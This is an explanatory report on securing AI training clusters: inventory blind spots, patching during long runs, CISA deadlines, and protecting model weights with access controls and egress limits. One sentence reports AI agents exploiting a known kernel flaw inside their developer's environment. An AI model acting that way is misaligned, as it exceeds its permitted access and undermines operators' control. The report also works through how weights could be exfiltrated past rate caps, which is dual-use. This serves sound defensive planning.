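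The usual scanning methods find much less below the driver. An accelerator normally has no network address, so a network probe can't discover it. Its firmware is stored on the device, so a scanner that reads the host's disk won't find it. To check the firmware, the scanner has to run the vendor's tool and know which versions are out of date.

A DPU needs its own inventory entry. The NVIDIA BlueField-3 in the *SkimROOT* (2025) prototype ran Ubuntu on 16 cores, with 32 GB of memory and 128 GB of storage. *Disaggregated Memory with SmartNIC Offloading* (2024) treats a host and its DPU as separate endpoints because each runs its own Linux. The BMC is a third computer with its own software. A cluster of 1,000 nodes, each with one DPU and one BMC, therefore has about 3,000 systems to track, and an agent on each host covers only a third of them.

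Operators often put baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which have had serious flaws, on a separate network. This is good practice, but it also prevents an ordinary scanner from reaching them, so the developer needs a scanner inside the management network. BMC firmware is usually closed, which leaves no way to install a standard agent.

The same goes for many switches, although staff can usually log in to them or query them. Some switches for InfiniBand, a network technology common in training clusters, have no management address, so a scan of IP addresses won't list them. Staff administer these switches through the network's central manager.

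The building also contains networked equipment, such as cooling controls, power systems and cameras. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that such equipment matters more when the attacker is a state. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, concluded in September that most federal civilian agencies had not met 2023 requirements for such devices. An industry coalition blames a "gray zone" between chief information officers and facilities managers. A developer that rents space from a data-centre company could easily have the same problem.

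### Federal scan intervals as a yardstick

BOD 23-01 requires agencies to run automated discovery every seven days and to start a vulnerability scan of all discovered assets every 14 days. They must use privileged access where the technology supports it and update the scanner's detection rules within 24 hours of each vendor release. If CISA asks for a particular scan, the agency must be able to start it within 72 hours.

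The federal deadline is much stricter than CIS for vulnerability scans, since CIS lets an internal server go three months between them. It is looser for asset discovery, where CIS calls for a tool that runs at least daily. The federal deadline applies to starting a scan, and CISA accepts that a scan of a large network may still be running when the next one is due.

BOD 23-01 appears to be still in force. In June 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04, which sets priorities for security updates and revokes two related directives, BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 (ExecutiveGov; CISA, 2026). The industry coalition that Starks covered in October still listed BOD 23-01 among CISA's directives. BOD 23-01 doesn't bind a private developer unless it runs a federal information system for an agency.

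The CISA directive is a good guide to how often to scan but not to how much, because it covers only assets with an IP address and, according to CISA, does not address hardware, software or configuration management. A cluster could meet both scanning intervals while its accelerators, their firmware and its containers were missing from the inventory. The directive is strict about isolated clusters, exempting only systems with a true physical air gap. A network that connects to the operating environment through another system isn't exempt.

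### Traffic that bypasses the host

According to *OnePiece* (2026), in ordinary network communication the processor copies data from an application into the operating system's kernel and then to the network card. Host firewalls and most host sensors work at the kernel stage. But each copy takes time, and accelerators that train a model together exchange data constantly.

Training clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA) to avoid the copying. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) divides the process into two phases: the application first creates a connection and registers a region of memory with the network card, and then data moves. For the fastest operations, the remote machine can read or write that region without involving the first machine's processor again. The memory can belong to an accelerator, so weights can leave a node without passing through the host's memory.

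An agent can record the set-up phase of an RDMA connection, which normally goes through the kernel, but it can't inspect the reads and writes that follow the way it inspects ordinary traffic. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) concludes that bypassing the operating system also bypasses all its security features and access controls. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) called for more attention to the problem when Microsoft Azure and Alibaba had already deployed RDMA at large scale.

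*RoCE BALBOA* adds that RoCE v2, the version of RDMA for Ethernet networks, has no direct support for encryption. It has some checks, such as keys for memory regions, but earlier work cited in the paper showed that attackers could easily hijack existing connections. The usual web encryption isn't available either, because the kernel plays no part in the transfer. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), this limitation can confine RDMA mainly to traffic inside a cluster. The textbook's remedy is encryption on the network card, such as Google's PSP protocol, which needs no work from the processor. This encryption would stop an eavesdropper on the fabric, but it would also hide the contents from any inspection device the developer placed there.

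Enterprise inspection devices also miss most of the traffic in a training cluster, because they usually sit at the network border, where data enters or leaves, and most of the cluster's traffic stays inside. Moving them inward would be difficult, since the BlueField-3 supports links of 400 gigabits per second and a large cluster has thousands of links. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that inspection and enforcement points "simply don't exist" in accelerator fabrics, and that enterprise monitoring may be infeasible at this throughput. Counters on switches and network cards can still show how much data moved and between which ports, but not what the data was.

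This blind spot is less serious for theft, because a thief still has to get the weights out of the building, probably over an ordinary network where border inspection can work. It matters more when an intruder is moving from node to node or corrupting a run without taking anything out.

### Why the management plane reaches so many nodes

Administrators can't configure thousands of nodes by hand, so they use central tools that have authority over all of them. Whoever controls the scheduler can start a program on any node, because that is what schedulers do. Someone who controls the firmware tool can install altered firmware across the cluster, provided the devices accept it. The fabric manager controls which nodes can communicate. An intruder with access to the BMCs can restart servers or boot them from a different disk image, and if many BMCs share a password, stealing it gives access to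 all of them.

The Foundation for American Innovation calls this plane a "blast radius multiplier", meaning that one compromise can cascade across a cluster. An inventory doesn't show that risk because it lists the scheduler as one server among thousands, and a scan may rank a flaw in the scheduler alongside the same flaw on a test machine. ExecutiveGov lists four criteria for urgency under BOD 26-04: public exposure, known exploitation, whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit, and how much control the attacker would gain. None explicitly counts the other machines that the asset administers, so a developer has to add that information itself.

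CISA's 2023 directive BOD 23-02 requires federal agencies to take certain management interfaces off the public internet within 14 days of discovering them, or to put strict access control in front of them. This is worth copying, but it only stops attackers who come in directly from the internet. A well-run training cluster should have no such interfaces exposed there. Its more likely problem is an intruder on an engineer's laptop that already has access to the management network.

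### What monitoring costs

Developers worry that security agents and inspection will slow training. No one seems to have published measurements of how much either slows a large training run. The closest experiments use single machines, inference or scientific benchmarks, and most of the tools they test are not commercial security agents.

Monitoring overhead varies widely with where the monitoring runs. *gpu_ext* (2025) adds points to a GPU driver where an operator can attach small programs. With these points enabled but nothing attached, overhead was under 0.2%. Observability tools that ran on the GPU itself slowed a small language model by 3–14% as it processed prompts, compared with 85% or more for versions built on NVBit, an older tool for instrumenting GPU code.

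Deeper checks can add much more overhead. *WarpGuard* (2026) verifies that a program follows the expected path through its code on both the CPU and the GPU. On one benchmark with long-running GPU programs, the overhead was 9.3× when it traced small blocks of code and 1.3× when it traced whole functions. Neither would be acceptable for a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

A security program moved to a DPU could still slow other software on the card by competing for memory. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) reports that competing memory traffic on a BlueField-3 reduced the performance of communication software on the same card by 17%.

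Results from one machine may also understate the slowdown on a cluster. Accelerators in a training run usually wait for each other at every step, so one slow node delays the rest. If an agent delayed each of 1,000 nodes in one step out of every 1,000, at random, about 63% of steps would include at least one delayed node. If the agents all ran in the same step, only one step in 1,000 would be delayed. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (2025) reports a trade-off between processor overhead and detection speed on a single node, and leaves tests on distributed clusters to future work.

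Developers should still take inventory. Staff can scan a node before it joins a job and again after it leaves, when there is no training to slow down. The slowdown matters mainly for monitoring that has to run continuously.

### Where a cluster is easier than an office

An office network contains laptops, printers and old servers from many suppliers. A training cluster has large numbers of only a few hardware models, and its nodes often start from the same system image. Staff can examine that image once, in more depth than they could examine every laptop, then check that each node still matches it and investigate any that differ. A flaw in the image will be on every node, but the developer will know where to find it.

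The scheduler already keeps a list of nodes, and CISA accepts querying management software as a way to discover assets. Many modern servers also support Redfish, a standard web interface for managing hardware. Staff can use it to query each server's baseboard management controller (BMC) for the firmware versions of the components it manages, which may include network cards and accelerators. This doesn't require installing anything on the host or interrupting a job.

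Redfish firmware reports vary in completeness by vendor. They are useful for finding outdated firmware but much less reliable for detecting tampering, because an intruder who has replaced the firmware on the baseboard management controller (BMC) can make it return the expected version number. Signed measurements from a separate security chip give better evidence, where the hardware supports them.

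A software bill of materials lists the components inside a piece of software, including those that other components brought in. When someone discloses a flaw in a library, staff can search these lists for it without scanning the cluster again. An AI bill of materials, such as the one Fazelnia and colleagues proposed, extends the idea to models. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for models and datasets. Such a list helps a developer identify which models a poisoned dataset has affected. Its accuracy depends on how it is produced, and a list that staff fill in by hand will soon be wrong.

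DPUs partly make up for the loss of host sensors. *SkimROOT* explains that in one mode, a BlueField-3 handles all traffic entering and leaving the host and can modify individual packets. Monitoring software there runs on a separate operating system, so an intruder can't switch it off just by gaining administrator rights on the host. But in the card's other mode, traffic can reach the host without going through the DPU's processors. The card also supports remote login from the host, which the developer would need to block. A DPU on the storage network has no access to traffic on other cards that serve the accelerator fabric.

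Specialised tracing can capture some of what asset scanning misses. *eACGM* (2025) notes that general tools for tracing the Linux kernel don't capture GPU use, events in the training framework or communication between nodes. Its system combines kernel events with GPU measurements and flags unusual patterns. It is designed to find faults and slowdowns, though some forms of sabotage might look similar.

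### An inventory of machines is not an inventory of weights

A developer couldn't locate its weights from even a complete device and software inventory. A storage server appears once in the inventory whether it holds no checkpoints or a thousand. An AI bill of materials may identify a model and its training data without listing every copy of the model's weights.

Copies of model weights accumulate quickly. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days writes 2,160 of them, although the developer may delete most. Compressed versions and conversions to other file formats add more, and inference servers keep local copies so they can restart quickly. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

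Government monitoring has a similar gap. The federal programme that collects agencies' scan results also has a data-protection component. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security issue guidance to help agencies implement that component, but the recommendation was still open in May 2026.

The data-discovery tools that CIS calls for at IG3 search storage systems for sensitive files and report where they are and, in many products, who can read them. Most were built for documents and databases, where they can look for card numbers, names or confidentiality labels. Weights are long arrays of numbers with no such text, but a tool can still look for very large files and the file extensions that AI frameworks use. It can also read the header of a format such as safetensors, which lists each array's name and shape in plain text.

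Searching for copies by hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, works less well. Every checkpoint has a different hash, and compressing or converting a copy changes its hash. Encrypting a copy does too, and also hides the header. A thief could do any of these in minutes, so discovery tools are best at finding copies that staff made carelessly.

Developers can get a better list by recording copies as they are made. The training software can register each checkpoint's location, version and owner when it writes the file. The discovery tool then only has to look for large files that nobody registered. It can search only machines that the developer has connected it to, so it will miss weights on a laptop that isn't in the device inventory.

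## Patching drivers, firmware and hosts during long training runs

Once a scan matches a cluster's driver or firmware to a known flaw, someone has to install the fix, possibly in the middle of a months-long run. Large operators do this routinely. It takes longer than patching office computers because an update can break a job that spans thousands of accelerators, and there are many nodes to update. The US government's latest patching deadlines also allow long delays for machines inside a private network, which is where a developer keeps its weights.

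### From advisory to resumed run

Patching starts with a vendor's advisory, which lists the affected versions and the version that contains the fix. Staff compare it with their inventory and decide how urgent the patch is. If the flaw is in a library inside the job's container, they can build a new image and use it the next time the job restarts. Lower layers are harder to patch. Their components often take hours to install and configure, or require a reboot, according to Meta's (2024) account of how it maintains its GPU clusters.

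Staff then have to test that the driver, kernel, device firmware and communication libraries work together, because a fix for one may require a new version of another. For example, a new version of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, may need a newer driver on every host. Meta lists 50 components that it updates.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes software problems encountered while training the Apertus language models on up to 4,096 GPUs of Alps, a Swiss supercomputer. Mismatched versions of two communication libraries made traffic between nodes unstable and restarts from checkpoints unreliable. One driver release introduced a memory feature that overwhelmed some processor cores, and engineers had to disable it until a later release fixed the problem. A defect in NVIDIA's runtime compiler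 was hard to reproduce in tests, but at full scale it made jobs almost certain to crash at startup. A security update could introduce similar defects, and a trial on a few nodes might not reveal them.

The need for testing can also leave old flaws unpatched. During the Apertus run, a race condition in the Linux kernel (a bug that depends on the timing of operations) frequently crashed nodes. A patch had existed since 2022, but the newest kernel validated for Alps still lacked it. Engineers worked around the bug by putting their own version of the fix into the NVIDIA driver module. Coles and colleagues discuss this as a stability problem, but a security fix in a new kernel would face the same delay. A scanner that relies on version numbers would also still flag the kernel as having the bug, despite the workaround.

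When the tests pass, staff drain the first group of nodes. The scheduler stops giving these nodes new work, and the running job either moves to other nodes or saves a checkpoint and stops. Staff install the update, reboot if necessary, and check each node before returning it to service. Meta runs three kinds of host verification, and its maintenance software confirms that a host has the required upgrades before it goes back into production. On Alps, a check before each job excluded any node with less than 90% of its GPU memory available.

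When the job restarts, it loads its latest checkpoint and continues. A planned stop loses little work if the job saves a checkpoint just beforehand. After a crash, the job has to repeat all the work since its last scheduled checkpoint.

### What a stop costs

Suppose a run uses 100,000 accelerators at $2 to $3 per accelerator-hour, and an update takes four hours from draining a node to validating it. Updating every node at once would use 400,000 accelerator-hours, worth $0.8 to $1.2 million. That is a lot for one patch, but only about 0.2% of the computing cost of a 90-day run. The true cost may be higher. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses Amazon's public prices to put the cost of 16,000 GPUs at $1.44 million a day, or $3.75 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the update would cost $1.5 million.

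The alternative is a rolling update. Staff replace a batch of nodes with spares that already have the fix, update the removed nodes, and use them as spares for the next batch. Training pauses only during each swap. Lao and colleagues report that a conventional restart averages 6.47 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, because every machine has to reload and reconnect even if only a few have changed. Their system, TrainMover, prepares the replacement machines while training continues. It cut the pause for a planned swap to about 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs.

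The table applies these times to the 100,000-accelerator run. This is optimistic, since pauses probably get longer on a larger cluster.

| Method | Time until every node has the fix | Total pause in training | Cost of the pause | Spare accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole cluster | 4 hours | 4 hours | $0.8–1.2 million | None |
| 50 batches, conventional restarts | 200 hours | 5.4 hours | $1.1–1.6 million | 2,000 |
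| 50 batches, 20-second swaps | 200 hours | 17 minutes | $56,000–83,000 | 2,000 |
| 18 batches, conventional restarts | 72 hours | 1.9 hours | $0.4–0.6 million | About 5,600 |
| 18 batches, 20-second swaps | 72 hours | 6 minutes | $20,000–30,000 | About 5,600 |

With conventional restarts, a rolling update in small batches loses more accelerator-hours than stopping the whole cluster once. Rolling updates also don't reduce the total maintenance time of 400,000 accelerator-hours, because each accelerator still spends four hours out of service. The saving comes from using spares that would otherwise be idle.

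Large operators already keep spares to cover hardware failures. Lao and colleagues report that Alibaba reserves 6% of its GPUs as backup, and that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in a cluster of 24,000. A three-day rollout in this example would need almost all of a 6% reserve, leaving few machines to replace any that failed during the rollout. A developer could avoid some pauses by swapping in updated nodes whenever a failure has already stopped the job.

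Slow rollouts carry a security risk that the table leaves out. Some nodes still have the flaw until the last batch is finished, and an intruder may need only one of them. Updating everything at once removes the flaw fastest, but a faulty update would affect the whole cluster. Meta normally uses what it calls maintenance trains, which take a few servers out of production at a time and apply all the upgrades due. It can also run emergency trains for urgent fixes.

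### Can a run be interrupted?

Large training runs can be interrupted for maintenance, although operators have good reason to avoid interruptions because one slow or faulty node can hold up thousands of others. During 54 days of training described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta recorded 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned, either for automated maintenance such as firmware upgrades or for operators' changes to configurations and datasets. Meta still achieved more than 90% effective training time. It reports at least one interruption a day from maintenance such as firmware and Linux kernel upgrades, although 47 in 54 days is slightly fewer.

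The largest clusters have grown several times over since Llama 3, and more recent figures from ByteDance are better still. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that productive training made up as much as 97% of the elapsed time in two pre-training jobs. This figure doesn't show how often ByteDance stopped to install patches, but it shows that a job can lose very little time to interruptions overall.

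Interruptions do reduce throughput more on larger clusters. Using a restart time of 4.45 minutes and Meta's reported failure rates, Lao and colleagues estimated that a job would lose about 16% of its throughput on 64,000 GPUs and 32% on 128,000. But unexpected failures outnumbered planned stops by about nine to one in the Llama 3 run. Developers therefore need faster recovery whether or not they patch, and it also reduces the training time lost to patching.

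*PIMS* (Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the maintenance system for Meta's fleet of millions of servers and gives the newest public figures on the pace of updates. Meta's targets for reaching the whole fleet include 45 days for a new operating system and 90 days for new firmware. These targets are for general deployments across far more than AI clusters, so an urgent security fix could go out much faster. However, a developer that used the 90-day schedule to fix a firmware flaw could leave some nodes exposed for three months after the rollout started.

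### What CISA's deadlines allow inside a cluster

Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), federal civilian agencies set the deadline for fixing each flaw by four criteria: whether the asset is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is listed in KEV, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and whether the attacker gains total or only partial control. CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE, but agencies have to determine exposure themselves. The table condenses the 16 possible results from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to applying the directive. "Next upgrade" means the asset's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, and "check" means the agency must also investigate whether attackers have already compromised the asset.

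| Type of flaw | Internal asset, not in KEV | Internal asset, in KEV | Exposed asset, not in KEV | Exposed asset, in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not automatable, partial control | Next upgrade | 14 days | 60 days | 14 days |
| Not automatable, total control | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Automatable, total control | 60 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

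*CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a summary by the scanner vendor Tenable, differs from CERT/CC's table on one point that matters for clusters. It puts every KEV flaw that gives attackers total control in the three-day group, whereas CERT/CC's table allows 14 days if the asset is internal and attackers can't automate the exploit.

A training node is normally an internal asset because it is not reachable from a public network. Suppose its kernel has a flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of the host. An attacker would first need a way onto the node, so CISA may well rate the flaw as not automatable. The fix could then wait until the next major upgrade, even if the node had model weights in memory. If CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue, the fix would be due within 14 days.

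A BMC (the small supervisory computer on a server) also counts as internal if it is on a properly isolated management network. For an automatable flaw that gives total control of the BMC, the patching deadline would be 60 days. Once the flaw was in the KEV catalogue, the deadline would be three days, and a check for compromise would also be required.

A public inference endpoint is exposed by design. An automatable flaw that gave an attacker total control of it would have a three-day limit even without a KEV listing. The servers behind the endpoint are harder to classify because they process public requests but may not be directly reachable. Automox, which sells patching software, interprets the directive to mean that an asset counts as exposed unless the agency can prove otherwise.

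Most agencies can sensibly allow long delays in patching internal machines, which frees staff for urgent work. Tenable reports that when CISA analysed one large civilian agency, only 1% of vulnerability instances fell into the three-day category, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But some of a frontier developer's internal machines are its most valuable ones. If it borrows CISA's table, it should set shorter limits for nodes that hold weights and for the management plane.

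For the required check for compromise, CISA's guidance recommends preserving data held in memory within 2 to 24 hours of a KEV listing and collecting evidence before patching, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Rebooting a node first would destroy the evidence in memory. But a copy of an accelerator node's memory may contain part of the model, so investigators would have to protect it as carefully as a checkpoint.

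### Who has to meet the deadlines

BOD 26-04 doesn't bind a private developer's own training cluster. It applies to federal civilian systems, including those that another organisation runs for an agency, but CISA excludes national security systems. A passage quoted by the security company VulnCheck limits it to systems that handle agency information. Inside Privacy reports that it binds contractors only if their contracts require it, although CISA encourages everyone to adopt similar practices.

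A developer that sells a cloud service to the government may have to follow related rules. Agencies must start meeting the deadlines in CISA's directive by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026) will apply its own vulnerability rules to all certified cloud services from the same date, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. It says that providers that follow its rules will meet the directive's deadlines.

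FedRAMP's rules are stricter in one respect, because providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless evidence shows otherwise. Under CISA's table, that assumption would change the deadline for an internal flaw outside the KEV catalogue from the next upgrade to 60 days. FedRAMP is also more flexible, since a provider need not fully fix a flaw if other measures ensure that it is no longer automatable or reachable from the internet. These rules would probably not cover a separate training cluster that handles no agency information.

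Many organisations take much longer to patch than CISA allows. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 to 43 days, about three times the longest period that CISA now allows for KEV flaws. Frontier developers may do much better than organisations in general, but a written patching policy is weak evidence that an organisation has installed the patches.

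### Three flaws with different kinds of fix

Patches also differ in how completely they fix a problem and who has to supply them. A flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a host's GPUs, needed two fixes. In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz found that a malicious container image could use the toolkit to reach the host's file system. NVIDIA released a fix for this flaw, CVE-2024-0132, that September. Researchers later found that the fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA released another in February 2025 under a new identifier, CVE-2025-23359.

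An operator that installed the September update immediately therefore remained vulnerable for about five months. A scan for the original CVE could have wrongly shown that the problem was fixed. The updates were relatively easy to install because the toolkit is ordinary software that runs when a container starts. While waiting for a complete fix, an operator could have reduced the risk by allowing only trusted images on the cluster. That is harder in a research environment where users bring their own containers, as they did on Alps.

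The difficulty with CVE-2024-54085 was getting the fix to the machines. The flaw was in BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server manufacturers, and it let attackers bypass the login and take control of the BMC. AMI released a fix in March 2025, but each manufacturer then had to add it to its own firmware, test it and release an update for each affected model before data centre operators could test and install it.

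CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue in June 2025. If BOD 26-04 had been in force, agencies would have had at most 14 days to fix it on internal servers, or three if CISA had rated the flaw as automatable. An agency whose server manufacturer had not yet released an update would have had nothing to install. A frontier developer in that position would have to rely on isolating its management network until the update arrived.

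GPUHammer, an attack that researchers at the University of Toronto published in 2025, exploits the memory chips themselves. An attacker who repeatedly reads the same rows of GPU memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows that belong to someone else. The researchers demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000, and in one test a single flipped bit reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. Follow-up work in 2026 used bit flips to take control of the host.

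The recommended defence is error-correcting code (ECC), a setting that stores extra bits so the hardware can detect and repair errors. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning inference by up to 10% and reduced usable memory by about 6%. If it slowed the 100,000-accelerator run by 10%, the lost time would cost $480,000 to $720,000 a day, more than a four-hour stop every two days would.

Training clusters are unlikely to face that extra overhead. Their accelerators generally use a different type of memory, on which the original researchers did not produce bit flips, and ECC is usually already on. Staff still need to confirm the setting on every node, because a driver's version number doesn't show whether ECC is enabled. Even when it is, several flipped bits close together can defeat it.

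### Flaws that nobody can patch yet

Even an operator that installs every update within hours can't patch a zero-day. CISA's deadlines don't help much either, because a flaw known only to an attacker has no CVE number, so it isn't in the table. Until the vendor has a fix, defenders have to rely on measures that don't depend on knowing the flaw, such as removing unneeded software, limiting which machines can communicate, and watching for unusual behaviour.

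Some of the remaining risk at a frontier developer comes from known flaws rather than zero-days. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents exploited a publicly known kernel flaw inside an OpenAI environment.

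## Protecting weight files and checkpoints, which have no flaw to patch

A developer can patch every machine it owns and still lose its weights, because anyone with permission to read the file can copy it from a fully patched system. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and patching fully prevents only one of them, attacks on flaws that already have a fix. It helps against several others, such as attacks on the login system's own code, but not against stolen passwords, forgotten copies or bribed employees.

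The count understates the value of patching, since attackers use some of these methods far more than others and often combine them. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had existed for more than two years. The attackers used the flaw to capture the employee's password, which gave them valid access. A prompt update would have blocked this route, but the later steps didn't depend on any flaw.

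Some exposures happen without an attacker. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. They had published a link for downloading open-source models, and its permissions covered far more than the models. Comparing software versions with CVE records would not have revealed the mistake.

### Ordinary controls on a file that thousands of machines read

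The calculations in this section assume a model with one trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, its weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). A checkpoint is larger because it also stores a more precise copy of each parameter, plus two running averages per parameter used by Adam, a widely used training algorithm. These three values typically take 4 bytes each. With the original 2 bytes, that makes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB.

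Baselines include several controls for a file like this. The most basic is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to take it. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people, perhaps the low tens, have authorised access. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or infeasible. RAND's compromise, from SL3 upwards, is to let authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

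Programs are harder to restrict than people. If 1,000 nodes share a 14 TB checkpoint, each needs only about 14 GB of it, so a developer could limit each node to its own slice. But when a node fails, a spare has to load that node's slice, and nobody knows in advance which slice that will be. The easy solution is to let every spare read the whole checkpoint, but then an intruder on any one spare can read it all too. A stricter design grants a spare access to a slice only when the scheduler assigns it, though whoever controls the scheduler can then obtain the whole checkpoint.

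The main difficulty with encryption is that so many machines need the keys. Decryption speed is less of a problem. Loading 2 TB in a minute means reading about 33 gigabytes a second, and server processors have built-in instructions that can decrypt data at that rate with a modest number of cores. At SL2, RAND calls for 256-bit encryption, with every key held in a key management system that verifies the requester's identity before releasing it. When a large job starts, hundreds or thousands of hosts request keys at once. The system can confirm that each request comes from an authorised host, but an ordinary identity check can't confirm that the host is still under the developer's control.

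Requiring two people to approve access to the weights works well for rare actions, such as exporting a copy, but not for routine loading. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped nearly nine times a day, and a restart usually means reading a checkpoint. Few developers would require two people to approve every restart. In practice, automated accounts have to load weights without human approval, which makes those accounts attractive to attackers. A developer can instead require two people to approve any change to the code that those accounts run.

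Logs have a similar problem, because a malicious read looks much like a legitimate one. If 1,000 hosts each read the checkpoint at nine restarts a day, the log gains 9,000 legitimate entries daily. Staff can narrow the search by comparing the log with the scheduler's records and investigating any host that read the weights without an assigned job. This doesn't catch an intruder who copies the weights from memory after a legitimate job has loaded them.

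Data-loss prevention tools, which inspect outgoing data for sensitive content, are a weak defence against a careful thief. Encrypting the copy defeats both these tools and data-discovery tools, and splitting it into unremarkable pieces may also defeat data-loss prevention. Data-loss prevention tools are more useful when they measure the volume of outgoing data.

NIST's catalogue contains controls aimed at this kind of theft. AC-3(2) covers dual authorisation, and SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent the unauthorised removal of data and to test whether they can. However, SP 800-53B includes neither in its low, moderate or high baseline. A developer could therefore meet NIST's high baseline without requiring a second person's approval or limiting how much data leaves.

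### Why size helps the defender

The time to copy a file out is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. The 2 TB of weights are 16 trillion bits, which take 1,600 seconds to copy at 10 gigabits per second.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 13 days | About 1,300 days |
| Weights at 2 bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days |
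| Weights compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days |

A theft at the highest speed could be over before anyone had read an alert, while one at the lowest speed would give defenders months to notice, and the developer might release a better model before the copy was complete. The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because a thief who only wants to run the model can extract just the weights from the checkpoint.

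Legitimate users rarely need to move weights out of a cluster anywhere near as fast as accelerators use them. VentureBeat gives the internal bandwidth of NVIDIA's Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, as 260 TB per second. At that rate, 2 TB would cross the rack in about 8 milliseconds. In normal use, the rack's output is mostly text, which is tiny by comparison. A developer can therefore make outbound transfers very slow without slowing traffic inside the cluster. Few other valuable files can be protected this way. A customer database, for example, has to send records to many other systems, and a thief may want only a small part of it.

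The advantage doesn't extend to secrets as small as the architecture, because no practical limit on bandwidth would stop them from leaking. Thiergart noted in her talk that a valuable algorithmic idea can be a couple of lines of code, and according to a later RAND report, such ideas can also leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

### How egress limits work, and what weakens them

Ordinary egress filtering controls where data can go and which protocols it can use. MITRE ATT&CK's *Filter Network Traffic* describes the usual methods, such as firewall rules that block unauthorised outbound connections. An allowed connection can normally carry any amount of data. An egress limit adds a cap on how much data can leave, whatever the data is and wherever it is going.

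To set the cap, a developer decides how long a theft should take:

cap in bits per second = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ time in seconds

If copying 2 TB should take at least a year, the cap on outbound traffic is about 0.5 Mbit/s. If the developer assumes a thief will compress the weights to 4 bits each, the cap falls to about 0.13 Mbit/s. The cap has to cover the combined traffic on all routes out, and intruders shouldn't be able to raise it. A limit in a software firewall fails if intruders take over the firewall, so RAND calls for hardware-enforced limits at SL4.

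Whether such a low limit is practical depends on how much data has to leave the system. A research cluster may send out little more than results and logs. A busy public service producing a million tokens a second, at roughly 4 bytes of text each, would need 32 Mbit/s for its answers alone. A thief who took over that entire allowance could copy the weights in under six days, but customers would notice. A thief who used only 1% of the allowance, hidden among normal answers, would need about 580 days. The cap still slows theft, but the developer also depends on monitoring to catch theft within it. Images and video would need a much higher allowance.

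RAND's experts argued heatedly over rate limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. Both could be right about different environments. The arithmetic supports limits around training and internal research much more strongly than limits at a large public endpoint.

Compression is one way around the arithmetic. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality that a thief may happily accept. A smaller model trained to imitate the large one would take even less time to remove. (Copying a model through its public answers is a separate attack, and an egress limit that lets the answers through does little to stop it.)

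Legitimate bulk transfers are probably a bigger weakness. A developer sending a new model to 20 inference sites within an hour needs about 89 Gbit/s of outgoing bandwidth. If it exempts the transfer route from the cap, a thief who can add a destination gets the weights at full speed. The developer can reduce the risk by encrypting each copy so that only the intended site can decrypt it, and by requiring two people to approve the list of sites. It should also end the exemption when the transfer finishes.

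Extra sites weaken the cap even without such transfers. If ten sites hold the same model and each allows 1 Mbit/s out, an intruder in all ten could copy the whole file in 18.5 days by taking a different tenth from each, without exceeding any site's limit. A developer should therefore set the cap for the whole organisation and divide it among the sites, though this makes each site's share very small.

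Physical media bypass the network. A pocket-sized drive can hold 4 TB, enough for two copies of the example model. A network limit is much less effective without old-fashioned measures like disabling USB ports, searching people as they leave and destroying discarded disks.

### What developers have deployed and what SL5 would require

When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights and egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's own safety policy and doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3. Anthropic published no figure for the egress limits, but said it expected the rates to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had broken deeply into its systems would find it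 very difficult to remove the weights undetected. This suggests the limits were not yet that low at launch.

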